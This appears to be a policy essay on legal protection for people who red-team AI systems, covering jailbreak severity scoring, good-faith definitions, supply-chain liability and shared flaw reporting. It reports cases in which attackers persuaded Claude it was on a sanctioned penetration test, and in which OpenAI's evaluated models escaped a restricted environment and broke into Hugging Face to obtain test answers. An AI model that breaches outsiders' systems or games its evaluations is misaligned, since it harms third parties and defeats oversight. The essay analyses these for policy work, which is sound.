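Without an agreed scale, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a jailbreak of Fable 5 was serious. Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the result as information apparently useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

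Anthropic then drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores for four things:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth, or how many different attacks the same technique works on;
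- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for instance, no fix is expected soon.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

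The framework is clearer than a secret rubric, but those who wrote it have a stake in it. Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding, the framework would score the finding's capability gain at or near zero, as Anthropic had argued. Measuring against existing tools is sensible for a single report. Over time, though, a company could keep scoring jailbreaks as trivial because its competitors' models were just as easy to misuse.

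A technique that is already public gets the full discoverability score, while one that a trusted tester keeps confidential can score zero. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a company that used the total score to set payments would pay the discreet tester less than one whose technique had already spread. Anthropic's cyber programme pays nothing, so it does not have this problem yet.

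0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes another scale, which scores jailbreak methods on severity, flexibility and real-world impact. Two companies using different scales could therefore put the same report on opposite sides of a threshold. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework applies only to hacking, so it can't be used to score a jailbreak that produces bad medical advice.

### The same promise over different scopes

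Suppose two health insurers adopt HackerOne's text word for word and display the same badge on their programme pages. Each runs a chatbot on a model it owns. The first lists its chatbot in its programme and asks for reports of harmful advice. The second lists only its website and claims portal. The insulin researcher can test the first chatbot with some confidence. If she tests the second, she has the same general authorisation, but the promise about bypassing technological measures may not protect her.

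A third insurer might list its chatbot as in scope but exclude jailbreaks. The text would probably still protect the researcher there, but only if she submits a report. The company may close that report as ineligible the day it arrives, so she should keep a copy.

If all 264 companies in Piao and colleagues' sample adopted the text and changed nothing else, 96 would still have no channel for the reports on which its main promises depend, and only three would be asking for jailbreaks. Testers would be better able to answer a legal threat, but they would know little more about which tests companies wanted.

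### Should scope be standard too?

Testers would benefit from a standard scope because a common legal text cannot shorten the time they spend reading each organisation's scope, and bug hunters rank unclear scope among their worst problems. A standard scope would also give a default meaning to the 115 silent policies.

Owners have good reasons to resist putting AI tests in scope. Someone has to read every report, and a company with no specialist in AI safety may be unable to tell a serious jailbreak from a harmless one. The bank Nubank excluded reports about its language-model applications only "temporarily", which suggests it wanted time to prepare. Many companies also rent their models and cannot retrain them.

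Scopes also change quickly. Piao and colleagues found 205 changes to what companies had published about AI flaws between 2018 and 2025, and more than half concerned scope or which flaws were eligible. Hundreds of organisations would struggle to agree on a detailed list, and it might be out of date by the time they did. A broad list would put off cautious companies, while a narrow one would repeat the present problem under an official label.

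A more workable standard would separate three decisions that scope lists now combine: whether a person may run the test, whether the company will read the report, and whether it will pay. Only the first needs to be the same across companies. Adopters could agree to authorise careful testing of any AI system they own and offer to the public, provided testers use their own accounts, and each could decide which reports to accept and reward. OpenAI's earlier policy roughly followed this approach for research on model behaviour.

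Some exceptions would be necessary, most obviously for biological weapons, where a company may reasonably want to know who the tester is before permitting the test. Adopters could at least use the same wording for their exceptions. HackerOne and Bugcrowd already let testers label reports with categories from a list of language-model application risks published by the security non-profit OWASP. That list is mainly about security, so it would need additions for problems such as bias or bad medical advice.

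Even this modest version would require more of some companies than of others. An airline gives up almost nothing by letting strangers try to make its booking assistant misbehave. A model developer would be authorising many people to attack the safeguards it relies on, and would have to work out which of them were researchers. It would probably insist on making that judgement itself.

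## Who decides whether a tester acted in good faith?

Usually the company that owns the system decides. It chooses whether to close an account or send a legal threat, and few disputes go further. Organisations also define good faith differently, so the same conduct can meet one definition and fail another.

### The definitions side by side

*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, the press release for the US department's 2022 policy, defines good faith in exactly the same words as HackerOne's Gold Standard. IBM (2025) borrows most of that definition and adds itself to the list of those a tester must not harm. HackerOne adapted the definition for AI research, while Anthropic wrote its own.

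| Text | Why the tester may access the system | Whom she must avoid harming | What she may do with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department and HackerOne's Gold Standard | Solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw | Individuals and the public | Use them primarily to make that class of devices or services, or their users, safer |
| HackerOne's AI text | For good-faith testing, evaluation, investigation or correction of a flaw or unintended outcome | Individuals and the public | Use them primarily to make that AI system, or its users, safer |
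| IBM | Solely for good-faith testing or investigation of a security flaw | Individuals, the public and IBM | Same as the Justice Department, but wait before publishing |
| Anthropic | Solely to find a vulnerability and report it to Anthropic | Anthropic's systems, customers, employees and other users | Tell nobody else until Anthropic gives written notice |

These definitions, except Anthropic's, are partly circular, because they describe good-faith research as access for the purpose of "good-faith testing". In practice, whether a tester meets them depends mostly on the other conditions, which are why she accessed the system, how careful she was, and what she did with the results.

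IBM and Anthropic turn the duty of care into specific limits. IBM lets a tester use a flaw only to confirm that it exists, not to move on to other systems. She must stop once she has confirmed it or come across sensitive data. Anthropic likewise allows only what is "minimally required" to prove the flaw.

Anthropic also lists conditions that have little to do with motive or care. For example, testers must not live in a country under US sanctions and must comply with all applicable laws. The second condition is awkward, since testers want a safe harbour partly because they are unsure whether their tests are lawful. IBM and HackerOne address that doubt by declaring the research authorised. Anthropic promises not to take legal action but never calls the research authorised.

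### Testers with more than one motive

Suppose a flaw in a company's chatbot lets any user open other customers' conversations, and assume that every text covers that kind of flaw. Four people find it in the same careful way, and each tells the company that day. They differ only in why they were looking:

- a bounty hunter who wants the reward;
- a consultant working for a hospital that may buy the chatbot, who will tell the hospital what she found;
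- a journalist who plans to write about it;
- an investigator gathering evidence for a customer who is suing the company.

"Solely" makes more sense as a limit on what a person does with her access than on why she took the job. It cannot mean that she has no other motive, because that would disqualify every bounty hunter, and HackerOne applies the word to programmes that pay. The consultant uses her access only to test, so her fee should not matter.

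The journalist is a harder case. A company could say that she accessed the chatbot to get a story, which is a second purpose. She could answer that she accessed it only to test it, and that the story is a use of the results. The results need only be used "primarily" to promote safety, and an article that warns customers about a leak arguably meets that requirement. HackerOne's AI text omits "solely", so under it she would not have to show that testing was her only purpose.

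| Tester | Justice Department and Gold Standard | HackerOne's AI text | IBM | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty hunter | Passes | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |
| Consultant | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes | Fails, read literally |
| Journalist | Doubtful | Probably passes | Doubtful | Fails, read literally |
| Investigator | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Fails |

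The consultant has trouble only with Anthropic. IBM restricts public disclosure, so she can describe the flaw privately to the hospital if she leaves out any customer data. Anthropic requires that her sole purpose include reporting to it, and does not let her tell a third party before it gives written notice. Anthropic says it will "generally presume" good faith if a tester meets all its conditions. A tester who misses one loses that presumption, but Anthropic may still decide that she acted in good faith.

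IBM also asks the journalist to allow a reasonable time, "as defined by IBM", to fix the flaw, and recommends publishing no sooner than 30 days after a fix is available.

The investigator fares poorly under all of these definitions because he uses the results mainly to win a lawsuit. But the company learns about the leak from him just as it would from the bounty hunter, and its customers are equally safe once it fixes the flaw. Because the definitions depend on the tester's purpose, they can exclude someone whose test did only good.

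### Who could make the decision

One option is for the company alone to decide. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester was acting in good faith, and Anthropic still did so in its bug bounty rules of May 2026. There are decent reasons for this, since the company has the logs, bears much of the harm if it trusts the wrong person, and may have to act within minutes.

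When a company judges whether testers acted in good faith, it also decides whether its own critics deserve protection. Longpre and colleagues call removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. A promise not to sue people who act in good faith protects testers much less if the company can declare, after an embarrassing report, that the tester did not.

If Anthropic changes its policy, the old version continues to apply to vulnerabilities that testers have already disclosed. This prevents Anthropic from changing the rules after a report arrives, but it can still decide later that the tester broke the old ones.

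HackerOne's guidance recommends that the company and the tester decide together whether the tester acted in good faith, because either side's first instinct about an action may be wrong. If they can't agree, they should look to best practices and standards.

HackerOne does not say who decides what counts as best practice. That may not matter much in conventional security, where testers have had decades to work out what is acceptable, but AI testers have much less to guide them. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that people's impressions of the norms varied widely, including on when to notify a company, which forms of red teaming were acceptable, and whether to publish the prompts.

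HackerOne's guidance has a rule against withdrawing protection retroactively, with an exception for clear evidence of bad faith, in which case HackerOne says the protection never applied. A company that changes its mind can therefore say it has discovered bad faith, so the rule does not settle who decides whether the tester acted in good faith.

HackerOne left both rules out of the statement that adopters publish, which helps the tester in one way. An adopter that publishes the statement unchanged has not reserved the right to decide whether a tester acted in good faith, so a judge could apply the definition without deferring to the company. Anthropic, by contrast, could argue that its tester accepted its discretion. But few disputes reach a judge, and until one does, the adopter will act on its own view of the tester's good faith.

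An independent reviewer could settle disputes about good faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted outsiders to play a similar role by reviewing appeals against account suspensions. They suggested the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that provides researchers with computing and other resources. Its non-profit partners, such as EleutherAI and MLCommons, could help. The reviewer would need funding, the company's logs and the tester's transcripts, and the company would have to accept its decisions.

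The Justice Department has a modest internal check. Before bringing a charge under the CFAA, a federal prosecutor must consult the Department's computer crime section. If the section recommends against the charge, the prosecutor must inform the Deputy Attorney General and in some cases get approval. The section's specialists work for the Department, but they did not build the case. A company could do something similar at little expense by requiring a second opinion from someone outside the affected team before its lawyers write to a tester.

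A court is independent, can compel both sides to produce evidence, and gives public reasons that later testers can read. However, the tester has to pay for a lawyer and may wait years to learn whether she was protected. A dispute also reaches a court only if someone sues, and hardly anyone will sue over a closed chatbot account.

### Midjourney and Reid Southen

Midjourney suspended Reid Southen, the artist who showed that its image generator would closely copy existing work, and no judge ever considered the suspensions. Longpre and colleagues found evidence that Midjourney had an appeals process, but they also cite Southen's case as an example of suspension without a chance to appeal. Midjourney's own account of the suspensions is missing.

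Midjourney's best argument that the artist acted in bad faith is probably that he deliberately produced images its terms forbid, then opened new accounts to continue after it suspended him. He was also not neutral, since artists have a financial interest in showing that image generators copy their work. Midjourney's terms at the time warned that it would "come find You" if a user's knowing infringement cost it money. According to Longpre and colleagues, it updated those terms to include penalties for this kind of research.

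Southen could say that he used accounts he had paid for, harmed nobody, and revealed a flaw that affected other customers. A customer who innocently asks for a picture of a space warrior might receive a near copy of a film still and get into trouble for publishing it.

HackerOne's AI text would not clearly have settled this in his favour. The copying was plausibly an "unintended outcome", but he would have had to report it to Midjourney and show that he used his findings primarily to make the system or its users safer. Exposing harm to artists is a different aim, even if users also benefit.

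If Longpre and colleagues are right that Midjourney gave Southen no reasons, he could not tell whether it objected to his images, his new accounts or his criticism, so he had nothing specific to contest. A duty to give reasons would have helped him more than a better definition of good faith.

### OpenAI and the New York Times

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Exhibit J to the complaint had more than 100 pages of examples of ChatGPT reproducing Times articles. In February 2024 OpenAI moved to dismiss parts of the case. In the opening paragraphs of the motion, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World quotes, OpenAI said that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products".

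OpenAI said that the results took tens of thousands of attempts, using deceptive prompts that violated its terms of use and exploited a bug it had committed to fixing. It also said that the person had to give ChatGPT parts of the articles the Times wanted it to reproduce, and that normal people do not use the product this way. Carrier Management (2024) reported that OpenAI did not name the "hired gun".

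The Times called OpenAI's hacking accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". It said it had only typed the first few words or sentences of its own articles. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024), the newspaper complained that OpenAI was treating the detection of theft as wrongdoing.

OpenAI's point about normal users is reasonable as a point about the evidence. If ChatGPT reproduces an article only after thousands of attempts, ordinary customers are unlikely to be using it to avoid paying for the newspaper. But it is a poor argument about good faith, because red teamers always behave unlike normal users. The complaint about deceptive prompts is weak for the same reason, since the researcher who poses as a diabetic also gives the chatbot a false story, and no person is misled. The Justice Department does not think that even using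 a pseudonym on a social network that bans them is enough for a federal charge.

The Times would still struggle to meet any of the definitions above. It collected the outputs to win a lawsuit, like the investigator in the earlier example, although OpenAI's commitment to fix the bug suggests that the testing may also have improved the product. Meta set a rule for this situation. Longpre and colleagues report that its Llama 2 licence ends a user's access if the user relies on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

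Longpre and colleagues also describe OpenAI as trying to have the lawsuit dismissed because the research was hacking. That overstates what the motion asked for. OpenAI sought dismissal of one claim in part and three in full, on technical grounds that did not depend on hacking, including that some of the copying was too old to sue over and that the Times had not shown that OpenAI knew of specific infringements.

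In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some claims in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) but let the main copyright claims continue, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). The ruling also covered suits by the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting. The surviving claims included one that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by their users. Stein found such infringement plausible, relying partly on the outputs in Exhibit J and on allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users.

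The disputed outputs therefore helped a claim survive, which is some comfort to testers who worry that breaking a company's terms makes their evidence useless. But the ruling does not establish that the Times acted properly. Judges at this stage generally assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the judge did not have to decide how the newspaper had obtained the outputs or whether that was hacking.

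### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems. Cathedral had spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's software directly, then sent AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents reached meeting transcripts, Slack messages, and information about salaries and job offers.

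Cathedral reported this through Anthropic's bug bounty. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including contact details for some customers and partners. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before the report arrived, and that it shut off the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of exaggerating the risk to national security. According to Inc. Russia, relaying the Washington Post's reporting, Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

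This was ordinary security testing, not AI red teaming, although AI agents carried it out. (Whether Anthropic could authorise anyone to attack software that belonged to its suppliers is a separate problem.)

Both sides have a point about the data. Under Anthropic's rules, a tester should avoid accessing data even if a flaw makes it available, and should report any she reaches by accident. A single harmless record might have been enough to prove that the agents could get in. Cathedral could reply that nobody can tell how serious an intrusion is without seeing what data the intruder can reach, and a company may be quick to dismiss a flaw that seems to expose only a contact list.

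Cathedral would struggle to meet a "sole purpose" test, because it sells cybersecurity services to the US government and a report about breaking into a leading AI company is good advertising. Most security firms that publish research also hope to win customers by it, though, so a strict reading would exclude much of the profession.

Anthropic reserved the right to judge all this itself while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, when news of a breach was especially unwelcome. Its accusation may well be correct, but outsiders cannot check it because the best evidence is in Anthropic's access logs and the records of Cathedral's agents. An independent reviewer with access to both could probably find out within days whether Cathedral had left anything out.

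A tester can find something important and still break the rules, so the value of a finding does not show whether the tester acted in good faith. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious, but their seriousness does not settle that question. He also thought that Anthropic could have handled its software suppliers better.

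Much of this carries over to AI red teaming. The limit on exploiting a flaw raises the question of how much harmful output a tester needs to elicit. One dangerous answer may show that a jailbreak works, but a company might call it a fluke, and a complete set of weapon instructions is dangerous in itself. The duty to disclose everything is also harder to meet when agents do the testing. A person who types 50 prompts can send them all to the company, but she may not know everything a group of agents did overnight unless she kept full logs.

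The harm to bystanders does not carry over to the insulin researcher, who works from her own account and reads nobody's salary or messages. A company would have much less reason to treat her with the same suspicion.

### Would a loose standard protect malicious users?

Companies worry that people who want dangerous instructions will claim to be researchers. Attackers already do this. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* describes a group that persuaded Claude it was taking part in a legitimate penetration test, a simulated attack with the owner's permission. Claude then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of a real intrusion, including stealing credentials. Investigators attributed the campaign to a state-backed group in China.

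Longpre and colleagues answer that protection depends on what the tester did, which the company or a court can examine afterwards. A tester who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose protection. They cite an argument from a 2022 proposal for research on social media platforms that a safe harbour built this way would enable no more malicious use than having no safe harbour.

In a hypothetical case, two users send a chatbot the same jailbreak, and both get instructions for making a poison. The first user repeats the prompt twice to confirm the result, stops, and sends the company her transcripts the next day. The second asks 200 follow-up questions about quantities and suppliers. When the company closes his account, he emails a short report and says it was all research.

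The second user has now technically reported his work, so the reporting condition in HackerOne's text does not exclude him, but the other conditions do. Two hundred questions about suppliers are not a test designed to avoid harm, and nobody needs the answers to make the chatbot safer. He would also have to explain why he reported nothing until he lost his account. The company's logs contain most of this evidence, so it can judge his good faith without direct knowledge of his intentions.

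The reply is convincing about lawsuits, except that a safe harbour would make it slightly harder to sue an impostor. The company could previously sue the second user simply for breaking its usage policy, but under a safe harbour it would also have to deal with his claim to be a researcher, which could take some time and money. A more careful impostor, who asked ten follow-up questions and reported promptly, might even be protected. But companies rarely sue individual users, and a state-backed group abroad has little to fear from a civil claim with or without a safe harbour.

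The argument is less convincing about harm that happens before anyone investigates. If a chatbot gives someone harmful instructions today, proving bad faith next month does not take them back. HackerOne's text avoids most of this problem because it lets the company block a suspicious account at once. The problem is more serious under a technical safe harbour, where staff might hesitate to suspend someone who says she is a researcher. Longpre and colleagues' pre-registration form would give them less reason to hesitate.

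### Detailed rules or a flexible standard?

IBM gives a definition followed by a list of rules. A tester can check her plan against the list before she starts, and IBM has less room to invent an objection later. The list also makes disputes easier to settle, because it is easier to establish whether she ran a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic, than to agree on whether she was careful.

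The weakness of these rules is that they were written for particular kinds of testing. IBM wrote its list for computer networks, and does not authorise social engineering, which means manipulating people, "or any other non-technical vulnerability testing". Read literally, that might rule out most jailbreaks, since a tester often only tells the chatbot a story. IBM also requires a tester to stop as soon as she encounters trade secrets, which is sensible on a file server but hard to apply to a chatbot that reveals part of its hidden instructions in its second reply. Anthropic avoids the first problem by forbidding social engineering only against its employees, contractors and representatives.

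HackerOne's AI text is closer to a flexible standard, with a few examples of conduct that may fall short. It can cover a method of attack that nobody had thought of when the company adopted the text. But a tester who can't predict how the standard will be applied may decide not to run the test. A standard also gives more power to whoever applies it, so it is riskier for testers if the company makes the final decision.

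Combining a general standard with a list of specific practices would probably work better than using either alone. The adopter could list a few practices that count as good faith in AI testing, such as using one's own accounts, collecting no more harmful output than is needed to prove the flaw, keeping complete logs, and reporting the flaw before publishing a working prompt. A tester who followed them would be protected unless the company could point to specific evidence against her. A tester who didn't follow them could still show that she met the general standard.

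Anthropic already presumes good faith, but its sole discretion lets it set the presumption aside without giving a reason. Companies that adopt HackerOne's statement don't reserve that discretion, but they don't presume good faith either. They could narrow this gap by copying two rules from HackerOne's guidance into the statement they publish: the company will not decide alone, and it will not withdraw protection afterwards. They would also have to name someone to settle disagreements with testers, which HackerOne has not done.

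## What if the system belongs to more than one company?

An adopter's permission covers only its own systems, but a single chatbot often depends on several companies. A tester with permission from one of them may therefore be testing the others' systems without permission. HackerOne warns at the end of its shared text that the adopter's promises bind nobody else.

### A bank's chatbot, company by company

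Suppose a bank offers its customers a chatbot. The bank wrote the chatbot's instructions, but it rents the model from an AI lab and the servers from a cloud company. When a customer asks the chatbot to send money, the chatbot passes the order to a payments service. The bank has adopted HackerOne's text word for word and lists the chatbot in its programme. Its three suppliers have published nothing about AI testing.

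A tester with an ordinary account at the bank runs two tests. She sends a jailbreak to see whether the chatbot will explain how to get a loan with forged payslips. Then she tries to make it transfer ten dollars between her own two accounts without asking her to confirm.

The bank has permitted both tests as far as it can, because she is looking for unintended outcomes, uses her own money, and will report what she finds. HackerOne's text covers any AI system "owned or controlled" by the adopter, and "controlled" may matter here. The bank cannot retrain the model, but it controls the chatbot's instructions and the actions it can take, and it can take the chatbot offline. She could reasonably hold the bank to its promise for the whole chatbot. That does not help her against the lab, which never agreed to the text.

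The lab's usage policy probably forbids the jailbreak, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's would. But the tester never accepted that policy. She has no account with the lab and may not know which lab it is. The contract is between the lab and the bank, and I will assume that it makes the bank answerable for what its users send. By adopting the text, the bank has therefore invited strangers to send prompts that put it in breach of that contract.

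The lab also receives every customer's question through the bank's one account, so its monitoring may show a request for help with fraud but not who typed it. If the lab suspends that account, as it would for any suspicious user, the chatbot stops working for all the bank's customers. A lab would probably phone a large bank first, but it might not phone a small company that pays by credit card.

The lab could sue the bank for breach of contract. To sue the tester, it would have to argue that she accessed its computers without authorisation or encouraged the bank to break its contract. Both claims look weak, because she used a page open to any customer and the bank had invited the test.

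The cloud company has little reason to care about a few typed messages. It would care if a tester sent enough traffic to slow machines that other customers share, or if a flaw let her move from the servers the bank rents into the cloud company's own systems. The bank could plausibly authorise research on the rented servers, which it controls, but not on the cloud company's systems, and a tester may not realise she has moved from one to the other until after she has done it.

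The transfer is riskier for her than the jailbreak. The payments service receives a valid order from the bank, but the tester caused it. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one accessing a site. A court that followed this reasoning might find that the tester accessed the payments service without its permission. Moving ten dollars between her own accounts does almost no damage, so the service would struggle to show the $5,000 of harm that the CFAA requires. If the chatbot sent the money to a stranger by mistake, she would find it harder to show that she had designed the test to avoid harm.

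| Company | What it has permitted | Whose terms the tests break | Whom it could sue | Account it could close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Both tests | None, because it has set its own terms aside | Nobody, if she acts in good faith | The tester's |
| Lab | Nothing | Its contract with the bank | The bank, and the tester on weak grounds | The bank's |
| Cloud company | Nothing | Possibly its contract with the bank | The tester, if she enters its own systems | The bank's |
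| Payments service | Nothing | Possibly its contract with the bank, through the transfer | The bank, and possibly the tester | The bank's |

She meets the reporting condition by telling the bank. The bank can add a filter or reword the chatbot's instructions, but only the lab can change the model. The lab's other customers may also be exposed to the same weakness. Somebody should therefore pass her report to the lab, which has promised her nothing.

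### What the bank can arrange

Under its bug bounty rules, GitHub, which hosts software projects, notifies the tester before it shares the substance of her report with an affected third party. It also first gets the third party's written commitment not to sue her or contact the police over the report. GitHub shares her name and contact details only with her written permission.

This would work quite well for the bank. The lab has good reason to sign, because it needs the prompt to fix the weakness and would gain little from suing an unknown bank customer. Anonymity also protects the tester better here than on the lab's own website, because the lab's logs may show only the bank's account.

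However, the lab signs the commitment after the test, and it concerns action based on the report. A lab that had already found the prompt in its logs could say its claim was based on the logs. If the lab refuses to sign, the bank has to choose between protecting the tester and getting the model fixed. GitHub does not promise to pass on every report, and it will not defend testers or pay their costs. It also warns that a court could order it to hand over information. Still, HackerOne's text has no rule about sharing reports with suppliers, and adopters could add GitHub's with few changes.

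A clause in the supplier contract would protect the tester earlier. The lab could agree that testing under the bank's programme is not a breach, that it will call the bank before suspending the account, and that it will not pursue the testers. The tester did not sign the contract, so whether she could enforce the clause would depend on its wording and the governing law. The bank should at least get the lab's consent to publish the promise so she can read it.

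The lab has a serious objection to a broad clause. Someone who wanted to attack its model could do so through the bank's chatbot, and the lab would have to rely on the bank to judge who was acting in good faith. The lab might accept a clause limited to banking subjects, which would cover the forged payslips but not weapons.

The bank could also give testers a separate copy of the chatbot, with its own account at the lab and a dummy payments service. Tests could not move real money, and customers would not be affected if the lab suspended that account. But the copy may behave differently from the chatbot customers use, particularly if the bank forgets to update it.

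Or every supplier could adopt the shared text. Each company would then authorise research on its own part of the system, and the bank would have nothing to negotiate. But HackerOne's main promises cover research "reported to us", so the tester would have to identify all four companies and report to each of them, and each would judge her good faith for itself.

Full coverage would be rare for a long time. Only about a fifth of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied offered testers any safe harbour. If each of the bank's three suppliers had an independent one-in-five chance of adopting the text, all three would adopt it in one case in 125. Big suppliers are probably likelier to adopt it, but even with a one-in-two chance each, all three would do so in only one case in eight. A large bank would do better to negotiate, but a small company cannot negotiate with a large lab and depends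 on the lab adopting the text.

### One jailbreak, several models

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models raises a different problem, because no contract connects the companies. Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak on one lab's model, joins that lab's bounty programme, signs its non-disclosure agreement and submits the prompt. A week later she tries the prompt on two rival labs' models and it works on both.

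Her agreement covers the prompt and her findings. She could test the rivals' models independently, but she cannot easily warn the rivals without revealing what she agreed to keep secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous, so a careful tester will probably say nothing. Approaching another lab first does not help if that lab requires a similar agreement. She could tell all three companies before signing anything, but she would be emailing a dangerous prompt to companies that may have no proper channel for it, and she might lose the bounty.

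The lab that received the report is free to warn the others itself. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security bodies and public databases. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but they found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

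All the labs would gain if everyone shared the flaws they found, but each does best by learning about its rivals' flaws without disclosing its own. Labs also have a more respectable reason for caution, since each additional recipient could leak a working jailbreak before anyone has fixed it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has brokered an agreement for sharing this kind of information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the labs to use it heavily and publish how much they use it. Until the labs publish this, outsiders cannot tell whether a report to one member reaches the rest. The bank would also need to hear about a jailbreak that works on the model it rents, and an agreement among labs does not guarantee that.

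So the tester has to do the work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. OpenAI's bounty form has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only three of the 12 reporting systems in the paper's comparison let the tester stay anonymous.

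### Sending one report to everyone

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool released in July 2026, lets a tester fill in one form and choose who receives it. She first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the tool directs her to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise she completes six required fields and any optional ones she chooses.

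The tool then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and suggests which developers, databases and security bodies might need it. She can download the report and send it herself, or have FLARE-AI deliver it. The tool does not require her name and by default does not store the report. This gives her some protection, although a company could still match the prompt to its own logs.

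Report delivery is unfinished. At the launch, Zhu and colleagues described the tool as a demo that delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers file reports on flaws they had already found. They left it to future work to measure whether people report more flaws or companies fix them faster.

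FLARE-AI also fits the bank's tester less well than it fits someone testing a lab's own chatbot. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the tester reached it to fix a flaw. The bank's tester may know only that she reached the model through a bank. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread through this kind of supply chain as another subject for future work.

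One of the organisations connected to the tool is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's specialists review each report that arrives through the tool and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators (companies that build products on other companies' technology). They can also give the flaw a public identification number and publish a note about it. CERT/CC is the most useful existing option for a shared flaw because it can investigate across companies and does not compete with any of them. It could tell the lab's other customers about a weakness that the tester had seen only at the bank.

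CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities, however, so a chatbot that advises diabetics to stop their insulin may not qualify.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a dedicated clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would take reports all year, check who the testers are, and grade each jailbreak by a common standard. It would then notify all the affected labs and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Everyone would keep the finding secret for a limited time while the labs fixed the jailbreak. Afterwards the tester could publish with credit and collect a lab-funded bounty, and the clearinghouse would publish statistics on how long each fix took.

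This would stop different labs' confidentiality terms from conflicting, because the tester would sign a single agreement that let them warn all the labs. But the secrecy period would be hard to set. If one lab needs two weeks and another needs three months, publishing after two weeks exposes the slower lab's users, and waiting three months keeps the tester quiet long after the first lab has finished. The narrower confidentiality terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for bounty programmes would solve most of this.

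The identity checks make sense for jailbreaks that produce weapon instructions, but would probably seem excessive for ones that produce bad medical advice. They would probably also deter some of the people who now hesitate to report for fear of legal trouble. A body that relies on the labs to fund its bounties would need protection against pressure to grade their failures leniently. A store of working jailbreaks would be a tempting target for thieves.

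FLARE-AI and CERT/CC do not authorise the test, and the clearinghouse as proposed would not either, so a tester might still be admitting a breach of contract to every company she told. The clearinghouse could solve this by requiring members to adopt the shared safe harbour, or by getting each lab to make, once and in advance, the commitment that GitHub seeks for each report. I think that would do more for testers than persuading companies to adopt the text one at a time, because joining would let a lab learn about jailbreaks that people had found in its rivals' models.

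### When a company's own test reaches outsiders

In 2026, AI models being evaluated at OpenAI and Anthropic entered the systems of organisations that had not consented. The companies had the right to test their own models, and they were running them without some of the usual safeguards to measure how well the models could hack.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the best-known case on 21 July. During a test, its models were allowed to install software packages through an internal service but had no direct internet access. They got out of this restricted environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to find the test answers. They also used four accounts on four other services. Presumably, neither the account holders nor the service providers had consented. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, another technology company, had also described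 access by OpenAI's agent.

Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that it had gone to law enforcement. The bank's tester faces a similar risk, because a supplier that detects her test may see only an attack, with no sign that the bank agreed to it, and may call the police before anyone explains.

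After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that Delangue chose not to sue but asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the models had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on defences.

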